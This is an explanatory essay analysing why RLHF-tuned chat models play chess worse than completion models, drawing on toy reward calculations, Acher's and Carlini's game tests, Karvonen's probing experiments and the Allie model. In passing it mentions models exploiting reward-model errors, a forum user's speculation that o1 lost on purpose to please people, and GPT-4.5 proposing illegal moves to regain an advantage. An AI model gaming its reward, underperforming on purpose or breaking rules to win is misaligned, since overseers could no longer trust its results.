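In one version, raters like the commentary, so it earns a reward of 2, while both moves earn 0. Multiplying the commentary's 0.10 by e² gives 0.74. The three weights, now 0.60, 0.30 and 0.74, add up to 1.64, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. In another version, the weak move earns 1 and the other replies earn 0. The weak move might be the pawn capture from the club game, which looks natural to a rater who doesn't see the point of the knight retreat.

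| Reply | Before RLHF | Reward of 2 for commentary | Reward of 1 for the weak move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong move | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Weak move | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Friendly commentary | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

When raters reward commentary, the strong move becomes much less likely, but it is still twice as likely as the weak one. Software that always takes the most probable reply would print commentary every time, and an experimenter who counts that as a failure to move would record a collapse in playing strength. If the software discards commentary and samples only from the moves, the model plays the strong one two-thirds of the time, as before.

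Discarding commentary doesn't help when raters reward the weak move. Among moves alone, the strong move's share has fallen from 67% to 42%, so the weak move is now more likely. The strong move started with twice the probability, so the weak one overtakes it only if its reward is higher by more than β × ln 2, or about 0.69 here.

The value of β matters as much as the reward. A reward of 2 raises the probability of the commentary to only 0.23 if β is 2, but to 0.86 if β is ½. A low β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives 5 to a gushing compliment that the model wrote once in a thousand replies before training, and 0 to everything else. After training, the compliment makes up 13% of replies if β is 1 and 96% if β is ½.

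### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes a model that can set the probability of each answer separately. Real training can only change the model's weights, and it estimates how to change them from samples of the model's own answers. Mukobi and colleagues tried RLHF with many different settings on models of about 7 billion parameters. The loss exploded in 37% of the runs, and only 15% raised the reward at all. A careful developer would do better, because those runs included bad settings and the researchers were promoting a rival method. Even so, a trained model is unlikely to match p* exactly.

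A different problem arises because the weights that determine a model's chess also help determine how it comforts a nervous speaker. Suppose the log odds of the strong move over the weak one equal u + s, which is 0.69 before training, and a score for warmth in conversation equals v − s. Raters reward warmth and never see a chess move. If training raises the warmth score by 1.6 and splits the change equally between v and s, v rises by 0.8 and s falls by 0.8. The log odds in chess then fall to −0.11, which makes the weak move slightly more likely than the strong one.

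The KL penalty would not prevent this, because the training program computes it only on the prompts used for RLHF. If those prompts are all conversations, a change in the model's chess does not increase the penalty. In a real network with billions of weights, warmth and chess need not conflict so directly, and a change that affects both could also improve the chess.

RLHF could therefore lower a model's chess results by making it more likely to reply with something other than a move, by rewarding worse moves, or by changing weights that its chess depends on. A better prompt or stricter software should fix much of the first problem. Fixing the other two requires a prompt that changes which moves the model chooses, or more training.

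### The alignment tax

On prompts from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the answer was supposed to come entirely from a given text, the InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

But RLHF lowered scores on several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues name SQuAD (answering questions about a passage), DROP (answering questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description), and a French-to-English translation test. They called the loss an "alignment tax", meaning that making the model suit its users had worsened its performance on other tasks that people may care about.

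Their remedy was to keep some pretraining going during RLHF. While one set of updates raised the reward, another raised the probability of ordinary text from the pretraining data, which adds a third term to the objective:

objective = average reward − β × KL + γ × average log probability of pretraining text

The number γ sets the weight of the extra term. Adding the term greatly reduced the declines on the four tests, and raters liked the answers about as much as before. It also worked better than raising β, perhaps because much of the damage lay outside the prompts used to compute the KL penalty. Pretraining text is far more varied than those prompts, and if it includes game records, the extra term also penalizes a model that gets worse at predicting chess moves.

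Mixing in pretraining text could work by preserving a skill that RLHF would otherwise have overwritten, or by preserving the habit of answering in the form a test expects, so we can't tell from its success alone what had gone wrong. HellaSwag, for example, is close to plain text prediction, and a model that has become more likely to explain itself could lose points on it while understanding the descriptions just as well.

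When OpenAI announced the models, it took a view close to the elicitation theory. It said the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and that tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. This is a reasonable argument that tuning can't teach a great deal, but a weaker one that it can't do harm, since a small change to the wrong weights is enough to spoil a skill that took a long time to learn.

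One comparison in the paper supports the idea that prompting and tuning partly do the same job. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text that, placed before an instruction, would make GPT-3 behave more like an assistant. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time without this text and 71% of the time with the better version of it. On the Elo scale, those results correspond to leads of about 301 and 156 points, so the prompt closed roughly half the gap. However, the gap measures what raters liked and is weak evidence about skills they never judged.

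Tuning also carried over to tasks that were rare in the training prompts. More than 96% of the data was English, yet InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could answer questions about code. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting.

### Confidence and exam scores

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining rewards calibration, as the 70/30 split in the club game showed, but the reward in RLHF does not. Mukobi and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as finding that RLHF makes calibration worse. According to the same report, RLHF left GPT-4's average score on a range of exams almost unchanged.

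The formula for p* shows how both results can hold at once. Take a set of exam questions, each with two possible answers, on which a base model gives its favorite answer a probability of 0.60 and is right 60% of the time. The reward model is usually a copy of a similar network, so suppose that it favors the same answers and gives them a reward of 1. With β = 1, the probability of the favorite rises to

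0.60 × e / (0.60 × e + 0.40) ≈ 0.80

The model still picks the same answer to each question as before, so its exam score stays at 60%. But it now gives those answers a probability of 80%, and its average prediction loss rises from 0.67 to 0.78. OpenAI's results are what one would expect if this happened to GPT-4, but they don't show that it did.

The same could happen in chess. A tuned model that always plays its most probable move might play exactly as well as before, while its probabilities become a worse guide to what club players do, which is what Maia was built to predict. If the model instead sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities, its play would change, and it would improve if its most probable moves were good.

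Mukobi and colleagues' method samples several answers, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains the model on it with the ordinary next-token loss plus a KL penalty. In their tests, this gave better calibration than RLHF. Some of the harm may therefore come from how RLHF optimizes the reward rather than from using a reward at all.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Training a network on a new task can make it worse at an old one, which researchers call forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that it causes more forgetting than online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it has just written. The paper attributes this to online reinforcement learning's tendency to favor, among the many ways of doing a new task, those closest to what the model already did. *Retaining by Doing* also attributes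 the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own answers.

Suppose developers want a chess model to greet its opponent. It currently writes "Good luck!" in 9% of its replies, "May fortune attend you" in 1%, and no greeting in the other 90%. Reinforcement learning that rewards both greetings equally, with a low β, makes nearly every reply contain one and keeps their nine-to-one ratio. The KL from the starting model is then ln(1/0.10), or about 2.3 nats. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from text that someone else wrote. If that person always wrote "May fortune attend you", successful training puts all the probability on that greeting. The KL is then ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, which is twice as large even though both methods teach the model to greet its opponent.

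This example measures only how far the model moves on greetings. The toy example with warmth and shared weights shows that we need experiments to find out whether a model that moves less on the new task also loses less of its chess. The benefit also depends on the data. If nine out of ten demonstrations had used "Good luck!", fine-tuning would have moved the model no further than reinforcement learning did.

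Lambert discusses this work in his textbook as implicit regularization, meaning that a training method can keep a model near its starting point without an explicit penalty. He also writes that RLHF generalizes far better across domains than instruction fine-tuning does. A chat model may still have forgotten some skills, since developers normally fine-tune it on demonstrations before RLHF. If its chess got worse, that earlier stage may be the cause, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole difference between a base model and a chat model to RLHF.

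### Playing to win and playing to please

RLHF uses very different rewards from the reinforcement learning that produced superhuman board-game programs. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison 2024). He argued that it scores what looks good to people because open-ended tasks, such as summarizing an article, have no equivalent of winning a game. He added that developers can't run RLHF for long before the model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. A program could check who won a chess game and use the result as a reward, but that would be a different kind of training from RLHF.

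The difference came up in an exchange about GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In *All of anaguma's Comments + Replies*, anaguma, a user of the forum LessWrong, described the model as a tricky opponent. It gained a large advantage in the opening, and when anaguma recovered and reached a winning endgame, it proposed illegal moves that would have put it ahead again. Another user, who told the model that it was Magnus Carlsen, said it played at the level of a good club player. *GPT-4.5 Can Play Losing Chess* (2025) gives a similar estimate and reports that the model also completed a game of a variant in which the aim is to lose.

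Someone had suggested showing GPT-4.5 finished games between grandmasters before starting a new one. anaguma could see why this might help a base model, but expected a model tuned with RLHF to try to play the moves most likely to win, with or without such a prompt. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that RLHF "doesn't maximize probability of winning". gwern said it maximizes a mixture of predictive accuracy, which comes from the KL penalty or added pretraining updates, and raters' approval. A rater might care mainly about whether moves are legal, or might like moves that are good but no better than the rater's own. gwern also doubted that developers include many chess games in this training.

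gwern is right about the objective, and Carlini had made the matching point about a completion model, which plays to continue the game record and not to win. InstructGPT's training data also bears out the doubt about chess. When contractors sorted its customers' prompts by use, the largest group, 46%, asked the model to generate text, and the rest were mostly questions, brainstorming, conversation and rewriting. Games had no category of their own, and only 3.5% of the prompts fell under "other". OpenAI may have used quite different prompts for GPT-4.5. But anaguma's expectation would need more than a few chess prompts. It would need raters, or a reward model, able to recognize a winning move.

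Raters who can't recognize a strong move could still improve a model's results by penalizing illegal moves. Suppose that 5% of a model's moves are illegal and that it loses the game at the first illegal move. It has a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves. If raters give illegal moves a reward of −3 and legal moves 0, then with β = 1 the share of illegal moves falls to about 0.26%, and the chance of getting through 40 moves rises to 90%. The model would win many more games, although it would choose among legal moves exactly as before. Raters who preferred moves no better than their own would make its results worse, as in the example where they rewarded the weak move.

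anaguma had raised a similar possibility in an earlier comment about another OpenAI model, o1. Seeing it do badly at something, anaguma wondered whether it was holding back on purpose, since losing might be the best strategy in a competitive game for a model trained to please people. The formula allows for this if raters enjoy winning and their enjoyment affects the reward. Poor play alone is no evidence of it, because a model that simply can't find the right move plays badly too.

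The formula also explains why grandmaster games might help a tuned model, as anaguma asked. The reward multiplies the old probabilities, which still depend on the prompt. In the earlier example of the model whose raters like commentary, suppose that a few grandmaster games at the top of the page raise the strong move's starting probability from 0.60 to 0.80 and lower the weak move's from 0.30 to 0.10. After the same reward for commentary, the strong move has a probability of 0.49 and the weak one 0.06. The strong move is now eight times as likely as the weak one instead of twice, but the model still writes commentary 45% of the time.

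## 2023: a completion model plays chess well and the chat models do not

Programmers were training general language models on chess games before anyone compared chat models with completion models. *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes an early attempt. The blogger asked gwern whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could learn chess from written games, and gwern's collaborator Shawn Presser had a working program within a week. The program predicted how the masters in its training data would continue from the moves so far.

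In *The Chess Transformer*, Noever, Ciolino and Kalin (2020) trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on 2.8 million games. It played recognizable openings but got weaker later in the game. About 10% of its moves were illegal, so people could play against it only with software that filtered those out. In 70.9% of the games it generated by itself, the higher-rated player won, which the researchers offered as a check on whether it had learned what the records mean. But every training record that included ratings listed them next to the result, before the first move, so a model could learn to match the two while ignoring the moves.

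### A prompt that looks like a grandmaster's game

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023, and Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter the same day that it played at about 1800 Elo. He had tried GPT-4 earlier and expected a rating of about 1000. He gave GPT-4 long instructions and descriptions of the board and had it reason step by step, but it lost badly to an engine with a search depth of one. For the new model, he wrote a PGN record in the style of a grandmaster's game and entered Stockfish's replies by hand. The model beat Stockfish at a level he estimated at 1700 Elo, lost respectably at the 2000 level, and never produced an illegal move.

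Slatton concluded that only the chat models tuned with RLHF were unable to play. However, he had changed the prompt along with the model. One person had replied that long instructions were a mistake and that the prompt should stay close to a plain list of moves. Another pointed out that someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months earlier, and thought this probably explained why the new model was so much better. Slatton did not know how much chess was in its training data, though he would not have been surprised if it included every professional game ever played.

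Slatton also noticed that after the model blundered, it could still predict the move Stockfish played to punish the blunder. The model could recognize the mistake, but only after making it. He thought that a tiny bit of search, meaning checking the likely replies before choosing a move, would probably raise its rating above 2000.

Carlini connected the model to Lichess so that anyone could play it. One of his colleagues won after the model sacrificed a rook for an attack that looked dangerous but didn't work, which Carlini thought was how a person would lose. He then tested the model on several thousand Lichess puzzles. A puzzle normally shows only a position, so he traced each one to its original game and gave the model the full record. The model solved a puzzle rated 2600 by finding a winning queen capture that looks like a blunder, but it failed some trivial puzzles, including one that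 needed only a pawn push.

### Acher's 878 games

Most of these reports were based on a few games each. Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, had a program play 878 games on a budget of $100. He tested two completion models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (573 games) and the older text-davinci-003 (73 games), and two chat models, GPT-4 (179 games) and gpt-3.5-turbo (53 games).

The completion models received a PGN header for an invented 2024 world championship game between Magnus Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812, followed by the moves so far. The model then wrote the next five or six tokens, usually enough for one move. In most games the software always took the most probable token (temperature 0).

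The chat models responded to this header with explanations or with moves the software couldn't read. Acher therefore wrote an instruction telling them they were top grandmasters in a serious game, and sent the moves as a series of messages. In the example he prints, even the model's own earlier moves are sent as user messages.

One opponent picked legal moves at random. The other was Stockfish at skill settings with estimated ratings from about 1300 to 2000. Acher calculated the models' ratings with FIDE's method, which adjusts the opponents' average rating up or down depending on the score. He did this once for the games without illegal output, and again with every illegal output counted as a loss.

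| Model | Type | Games against Stockfish | Games with illegal output | Elo, legal games only | Elo, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 70 (16%) | 1743 | 1696 |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 52 | 51 (98%) | none | none |
| GPT-4 | chat | 94 | 30 (32%) | 1371 | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 28 (93%) | none | none |

In its 369 legal games, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 142 points, or 38%, against opponents who must have averaged a little over 1800. About a quarter of its games used a temperature of 0.8, at which the software samples among the likely moves, and these games lowered its average. Counting all games, the model's rating was 1742 at temperature 0 and 1519 at 0.8. Acher settled on an estimate of 1750, give or take 50, but warns that Stockfish's ratings at reduced skill are rough.

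The model could also play positions that it can't have memorized. Acher began 73 games with ten random moves, and the model made an illegal move in only two of them. Against the random opponent, it won 44 games, drew one, and produced illegal output in another 16, mostly by promoting a pawn without naming the new piece.

GPT-4 averaged 48 moves per game against Stockfish but played badly. It scored 4.5 points in its 64 legal games. In legal games, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was 372 rating points stronger, which gives it an expected score of about 90% against GPT-4, so illegal moves account for only part of GPT-4's weakness. Against the random opponent, GPT-4 won nearly every game it finished legally, but 26 of its 85 games ended in illegal output. In eight of those, it wrote a move number with no move after it.

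Of gpt-3.5-turbo's 30 games against Stockfish, 28 ended in illegal output and two in defeat. It played 23 games against the random opponent, winning six and losing 17 through illegal output.

### Why the games don't isolate RLHF

In Acher's games, the chat models played much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, at least with the setup he used. He concluded that tuning a GPT model for chat harms its chess, and he considered the games the first firm proof of such harm on a clearly specified task. But they don't show that RLHF was the cause.

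OpenAI had tuned the strongest of the four models in the comparison to follow instructions, as Carlini noted when he introduced it, so it was not a base model. If OpenAI tuned it the same way as InstructGPT, this model had also gone through RLHF.

Giving a model text to continue is not enough to get good chess either. text-davinci-003 was also a completion model and received the same kind of game record. Across its 73 games, including those against the random opponent, Acher found illegal moves in 72. They looked like proper chess moves, but the pieces could not reach the squares. text-davinci-003 lost the one legal game in 16 moves. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may have been stronger because of more chess in its training data, a larger network, or something else that OpenAI did not publish.

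Several differences confound the comparison between GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The models differ in their pretraining and tuning. GPT-4 received an instruction and a conversation, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received a header and a game. When GPT-4 promoted a pawn without naming a piece, Acher's software added a queen, but it counted the same omission by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as illegal.

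Gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct have the most similar names, but they differ enormously in how well they play chess. If both came from the same pretrained network, the difference would have to come from the later tuning or from the way Acher presented the game. But he points out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the models were related or what data each had learned from, and their names are not much of a guide. Willison (2024) reports in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* that OpenAI described gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that year as having "Similar capabilities as GPT-3 era models".

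Acher considered most of these objections. He suggested that the right prompt might improve GPT-4's play, that GPT-4 might have trained on different chess games, or that fine-tuning might have permanently damaged its chess ability. He still thought tuning for chat was the main reason the chat models played worse.

To isolate the effect of RLHF, an experimenter would have to apply it to a copy of a pretrained network, then have the copy and the original play from the same game records with the same software. If the copy played worse, the experimenter would still need to find out whether it had lost the skill. Researchers later tried to do this with better prompts and light fine-tuning.

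### Games between players rated 1800 or more

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 OpenAI paper about training strong models on the judgments of weaker ones, describes GPT-4's chess data in an appendix. The pretraining data included chess games in PGN, but only games with players rated 1800 or higher. These records contain the moves people played, which were not always the best ones.

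A filter like this can change a predictor's chess a great deal. Take the club game in which 70% of players captured the pawn and 30% found the winning knight retreat. Suppose that a quarter of those players were rated above 1800, and that 60% of them retreated the knight, compared with 20% of everyone else. Together they give the original figure:

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30

A network trained on all the games gives the retreat a probability of 0.30, so at temperature 0 it always captures the pawn. A network trained only on the stronger players' games gives the retreat a probability of 0.60, so it always retreats. Both networks predict their training data perfectly, and neither has a preference for winning.

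The filter also makes it less likely that GPT-4 played badly because it had seen only bad chess. GPT-4 may still have seen too few games, since the paper doesn't give the number. The filter doesn't establish what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from, though OpenAI may have used the same collection for both models.

The paper's own chess experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, without chat tuning. The researchers gave each model the moves leading up to a puzzle and checked whether its most probable next move was the solution. Larger models solved more of the puzzles, with no extra training. This shows the base models had some chess skill, though a puzzle score can't be converted into a rating for full games.

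They also trained a larger model on a smaller one's answers. The smaller model learned from 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions, then guessed the solutions to another 50,000, and the larger model trained on those guesses. When the smaller model was much weaker, the larger one sometimes solved fewer puzzles than it had with no puzzle training. Tuning a model toward a weak player's choices can therefore make it perform worse at chess, though raters in ordinary RLHF probably judge few chess moves.

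### "1-0" as a prediction

In six of the 70 games where gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced illegal output, or 1.4% of all its games, it tried a move that the rules forbid, such as moving a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. In 49 others it wrote "1-0", which in a PGN record means that White has won, and in four it wrote "1-", apparently the start of the same thing. In another six it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece. In the remaining five it opened a curly bracket, which begins a comment in PGN, and started on a clock reading or a note.

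The model had Black in all but one of the "1-0" games. Acher checked 48 of the positions with Stockfish. White could force checkmate in 19 and had a clear advantage in 25. The other four were unclear.

The model's "1-0" could be interpreted as a resignation. Acher takes a middle view, that it was an accident of text completion based on an accurate evaluation of the position. Strong players usually resign when they are lost, so their game records end at such positions, and a good predictor of those records should write the result there. A program built to win has no reason to resign, since its opponent might still blunder.

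The header may have encouraged this. Acher's header gave the result as "1-0" from the start, and he describes no different header for the games in which the model had Black. In those games the model was continuing a record of a game that Black had lost. In the example of the club game, players who captured the pawn won half their games and those who retreated the knight won 90%. If there are no draws, the share of retreats among the games the player lost is

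P(retreat | loss) = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.08

A header that lists the result as a loss would therefore cut the chance of the best move from 30% to 8%. The real model was much less sensitive to the header. Across all games, its rating was 1715 with White and 1671 with Black, and moving first would explain some of that difference. The listed result seems to have affected when the model ended the game record more than how well it played before that.

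The rating also depends on how one treats "1-0". The 1743 rating is too generous because it leaves out games that the model was losing. The 1696 rating is perhaps too harsh because it counts a missing "Q" as a loss. If one counts the 48 "1-0" games with Black as resignations and drops the other illegal games, the model scores 142 points out of 417, which corresponds to a rating of about 1710.

### The same position with a strange history

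Carlini found a more direct sign that the model was predicting players and not just evaluating the board. He used a program that takes a chess position and finds a legal but bizarre series of moves leading to it. In one case, a player gives away the queen to a pawn while trying to promote a pawn to a knight. The final position is the same as in the real game, so the best move is too. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when given these histories.

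He offered two explanations. The model may have inferred from the odd moves that the players were weak and predicted a weak player's next move. Or the odd moves may have made it lose track of where the pieces were.

Adam Karvonen's experiments in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* help distinguish these explanations. He trained two small networks from scratch to predict 16 million Lichess games one character at a time. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest skill level, which corresponds to a rating of roughly 1400. Karvonen checked 100 of its games, and by the tenth turn none matched any game in the training data.

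To test whether this network tracks the board, he trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as empty or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece. The probes were right 99.6% of the time. Probes on a network with random weights were still right 74.7% of the time, because so many squares are predictable.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the pattern for that piece from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the network relies on its internal board, it should then play as if the piece were gone. Without the edit, the network usually moved that piece, so 40.5% of its moves were legal on a board without it. The edit raised this to 92%.

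He then did something similar with skill. His probe for telling players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 was right 90.5% of the time, against 69.3% for the random network. Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and again over 2,000 games by weak ones, and took the difference between the averages as a skill vector, v. While the network played, he changed its activations x to

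x′ = x + αv

where α sets the size of the change. A positive α makes the activations look more like those for strong players' games, and a negative α does the opposite. The weights that do the rest of the calculation stay as they were. He had the larger network play 5,000 games against Stockfish under each condition, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Start of the game | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
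|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Subtracting the skill vector lowered the network's playing strength from the normal starting position by almost 500 Elo points, although Karvonen made sure that over 98% of its moves remained legal. Adding the vector made little difference from that position. He suggests that the network couldn't play as well as the average training game, which was at 1690 Elo, so it had little unused skill for the vector to bring out.

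The random moves put the network in the same situation as Carlini's strange histories. Its score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, and adding the skill vector raised it to 43.2%, recovering about half of the loss, or some 230 Elo points. So a good part of the drop came from the network predicting weak players. The other half could be real confusion about the board, or the skill vector may be too crude to undo the whole effect. Karvonen's skill probe also classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skill. This is weaker evidence than the change in results, because the probe was trained only on ordinary games and might label any strange game as low-skill.

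This experiment used a small network trained only on chess, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may work differently. But the result suggests how a chat model could play badly without having lost any skill. If the conversation around the moves resembles the conversation around weak players' games, or if tuning shifted the model's estimate of the players' skill, the model would predict weaker moves. Cues about skill seem to affect at least one chat model. *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports that gpt-3.5-turbo did markedly better when asked for the best move in games between players rated at least 1800 than in games between players rated below 1400.

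Acher's and Carlini's remarks about headers seem to suggest the opposite. Carlini thought the famous names and high ratings didn't matter much, but he didn't test this. Acher tried a different header, with other players at a tournament in Rennes, and the model got a rating of 1752, compared with 1742 for the original. But the players in his second header had ratings of 2737 and 2612, so it still described a game between grandmasters, and the test gives little evidence about how a header with two beginners would affect the model's play.

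### Allie, a model that also predicts resignations

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* introduces Allie, a chess model that a team at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and Visa Research designed to do what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct seems to do by accident. The team started from the weights of a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters and trained it on 91 million fast games from Lichess. At each turn, Allie predicts the next move, how long a person would think about it, and who will win.

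Allie also receives both players' ratings. The researchers did not give each rating its own token, because few games exist for any exact number. They let Allie learn one list of numbers for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and mix the two for everything in between. For a player rated k,

token for k = γ × (token for 500) + (1 − γ) × (token for 3000), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

A rating of 1750 is an equal mixture. At 2500, the token for 3000 makes up 80%.

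On 884,049 positions from games between people, Allie's most probable move matched the person's move 55.7% of the time. The Maia networks matched 51.6%, even though the researchers always chose the network closest to the players' ratings. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct matched 53.7% with Carlini's header, which describes every game as one between Kasparov and Carlsen. This general language model thus predicted ordinary players' moves better than Maia, which was built for that purpose, but it is a far larger network and may have seen many more games.

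Resigning is another token that Allie can predict. The researchers counted Allie as resigning when that token was more probable than every legal move and its estimate of its chances was close to hopeless. By this rule, Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person had resigned and in 0.1% of those where the person had played on. This helps explain how a completion model could output "1-0" at the right moments without deciding to give up.

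Allie's estimate of who will win is also a prediction about people. In one endgame White had an extra queen, and Stockfish gave White a 98% chance of winning, but Allie gave Black a 75% chance. The researchers think Allie inferred from the earlier moves that White was short of time. In an opening where Black was objectively winning but needed to find several precise moves, Allie gave White the better chance, and the person playing Black lost within five moves.

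Strong players were harder to imitate than ordinary ones. The researchers had Allie and Maia play 7,483 games against people on Lichess. When Allie chose its moves by prediction alone, it matched most opponents' strength fairly well but scored only 11.1% against those rated above 2400. It still lost 75% of its games against them when it was given a rating of 2500 and always played its most probable move. Putting a high rating at the start of a game doesn't let the network calculate more than it can in a single pass.

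They then added the kind of search that Slatton had proposed. Before moving, Allie tries out continuations, about 50 per position on average and more where a person would think longer. Against opponents rated 2500, its performance rose from 2136 to 2528. The paper describes this search as choosing move probabilities π that maximize

average predicted result under π − λ × (the KL of π measured from Allie's human-like probabilities)

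This has the same form as the RLHF objective, with the predicted result of the game in place of the raters' approval. In the club game, let a win count as 1 and a loss as −1. The knight retreat, which wins 90% of the time, is then worth 0.8, and the pawn capture, which wins half the time, is worth 0. If λ is ½, the probability of the retreat rises from 0.30 to

0.30 × e^1.6 / (0.30 × e^1.6 + 0.70) ≈ 0.68

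With search, Allie still matched people's moves 55.9% of the time, slightly more often than without it, because looking ahead helps it predict the moves of players rated 2300 Elo and above.

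## 2023–2024: tests of whether chat training removed the chess skill or hid it

By the end of 2023, the poor chess of OpenAI's chat models had at least four possible explanations. One was that tuning had overwritten the skill by changing weights it depended on. In that case, no prompt should bring back the old level, and the model would have to relearn much of its chess.

Alternatively, the skill may still be in the weights, but a conversation may not elicit it because the games in the pretraining data were mostly written as continuous records. If so, the same weights should play much better when the prompt looks more like a game record.

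The models may also have seen different amounts of chess in pretraining. If this were the whole explanation, a base model and a chat model made from it would play equally well.

Finally, the tuned model may now be writing as a friendly assistant who plays like a casual amateur, instead of continuing a game between strong players. Maia-2 also played like an amateur at low rating settings. If so, we would expect the tuned model to make legal but weak moves, and better ones when the prompt suggests strong players. More than one of these explanations could be true.

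### The same game in two formats

Many videos show ChatGPT confidently making illegal chess moves. But in *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a forum user wrote that ChatGPT could play at a rating of around 1000 if prompted correctly. The user acknowledged in a later note that this was far below gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

*Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a paper from the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, tested the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo more systematically. It used about 6,000 Lichess games between people with at least 30 minutes per player, 500 games between Stockfish 16 engines at five skill levels, and 300 games that gpt-3.5-turbo or gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had played. The researchers stopped each game at a random point, no earlier than the third turn, and had the model choose the next move at temperature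 1. They recorded how often the move was illegal and used Stockfish to calculate the regret of the legal moves.

They presented the games in two ways. In the whole-game prompts, a system message (instructions placed before the conversation) told the model it was a chess tutor, and one user message contained all the moves so far. In the move-by-move prompts, each move was a separate message, with the user playing one side and the assistant the other. One version of the move-by-move prompts replaced chess notation with phrases such as "pawn to e4".

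Some small changes to the whole-game prompt had large effects. Asking for play at a 2000 Elo level made little difference, but repeating the task at the end of the user's message, with a request to leave out commentary, helped a great deal. Adding three examples meant to show the correct move format made results much worse, which surprised the researchers. One of the examples, "aRxd3#", was written incorrectly, because the letter for the rook should come first. That error may have contributed, but they did not test a corrected version.

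Among the prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a chess move, the model made illegal moves just over 25% of the time with the worst prompt and about 5% with the best. The weights were the same for every prompt, so neither overwriting nor a shortage of chess data can explain the differences. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves only about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White.

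The two models did not get equivalent prompts, however. The completion model received a championship header like Acher's, except that it always listed the model's side as the winner. The chat model received no header. And since users could reach gpt-3.5-turbo only through a conversation, even its whole-game prompts put the game inside a user's message. A fairer comparison could have given gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a conversation typed out as plain text to continue. If it had then made illegal moves much more often, that would have been evidence that the format, rather than the tuning, caused the chat model's illegal moves.

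### Were the legal moves any worse?

With the best prompts, the chat model's average regret was too close to the completion model's to tell them apart with confidence. If tuning had made gpt-3.5-turbo write as a weak player, its legal moves should have been noticeably worse. This is some evidence against that explanation, at least for this model and these prompts.

But the comparison probably understates any difference. Regret can be calculated only for legal moves, so the researchers compared groups of prompts on positions where none of them had produced an illegal move. They point out that this removes many of the positions where the models were most likely to make mistakes.

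Suppose that 90 of 100 positions are easy and both models lose an average of 10 centipawns in each. In the other ten, the chat model loses an average of 200 and the completion model 100. Over all 100 positions, the averages are 29 and 19, a difference of 10 centipawns. If illegal moves remove eight of the ten hard positions, the averages become about 14 and 12. The difference shrinks to about 2 centipawns, which would be easy to miss because regret varies widely from move to move.

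Asking for 2000-level play had changed little, yet gpt-3.5-turbo did better in strong players' games than in weak players' games. It may infer the level of play from the moves and largely ignore the stated rating. But the positions also differed, and those from strong players' games may have been more like the ones in its training data.

### What a 5% error rate does to a game

In the earlier example of raters who penalize illegal moves, a small change in the rate of such moves made a large difference over a full game. The same calculation applies to the MATS results. If each move has the same independent probability q of being illegal, then

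P(all 40 legal) = (1 − q)^40

| Illegal moves | Average number of moves up to the first illegal one | Chance of 40 legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 20 | 13% |
| 0.25% | 400 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 96% |

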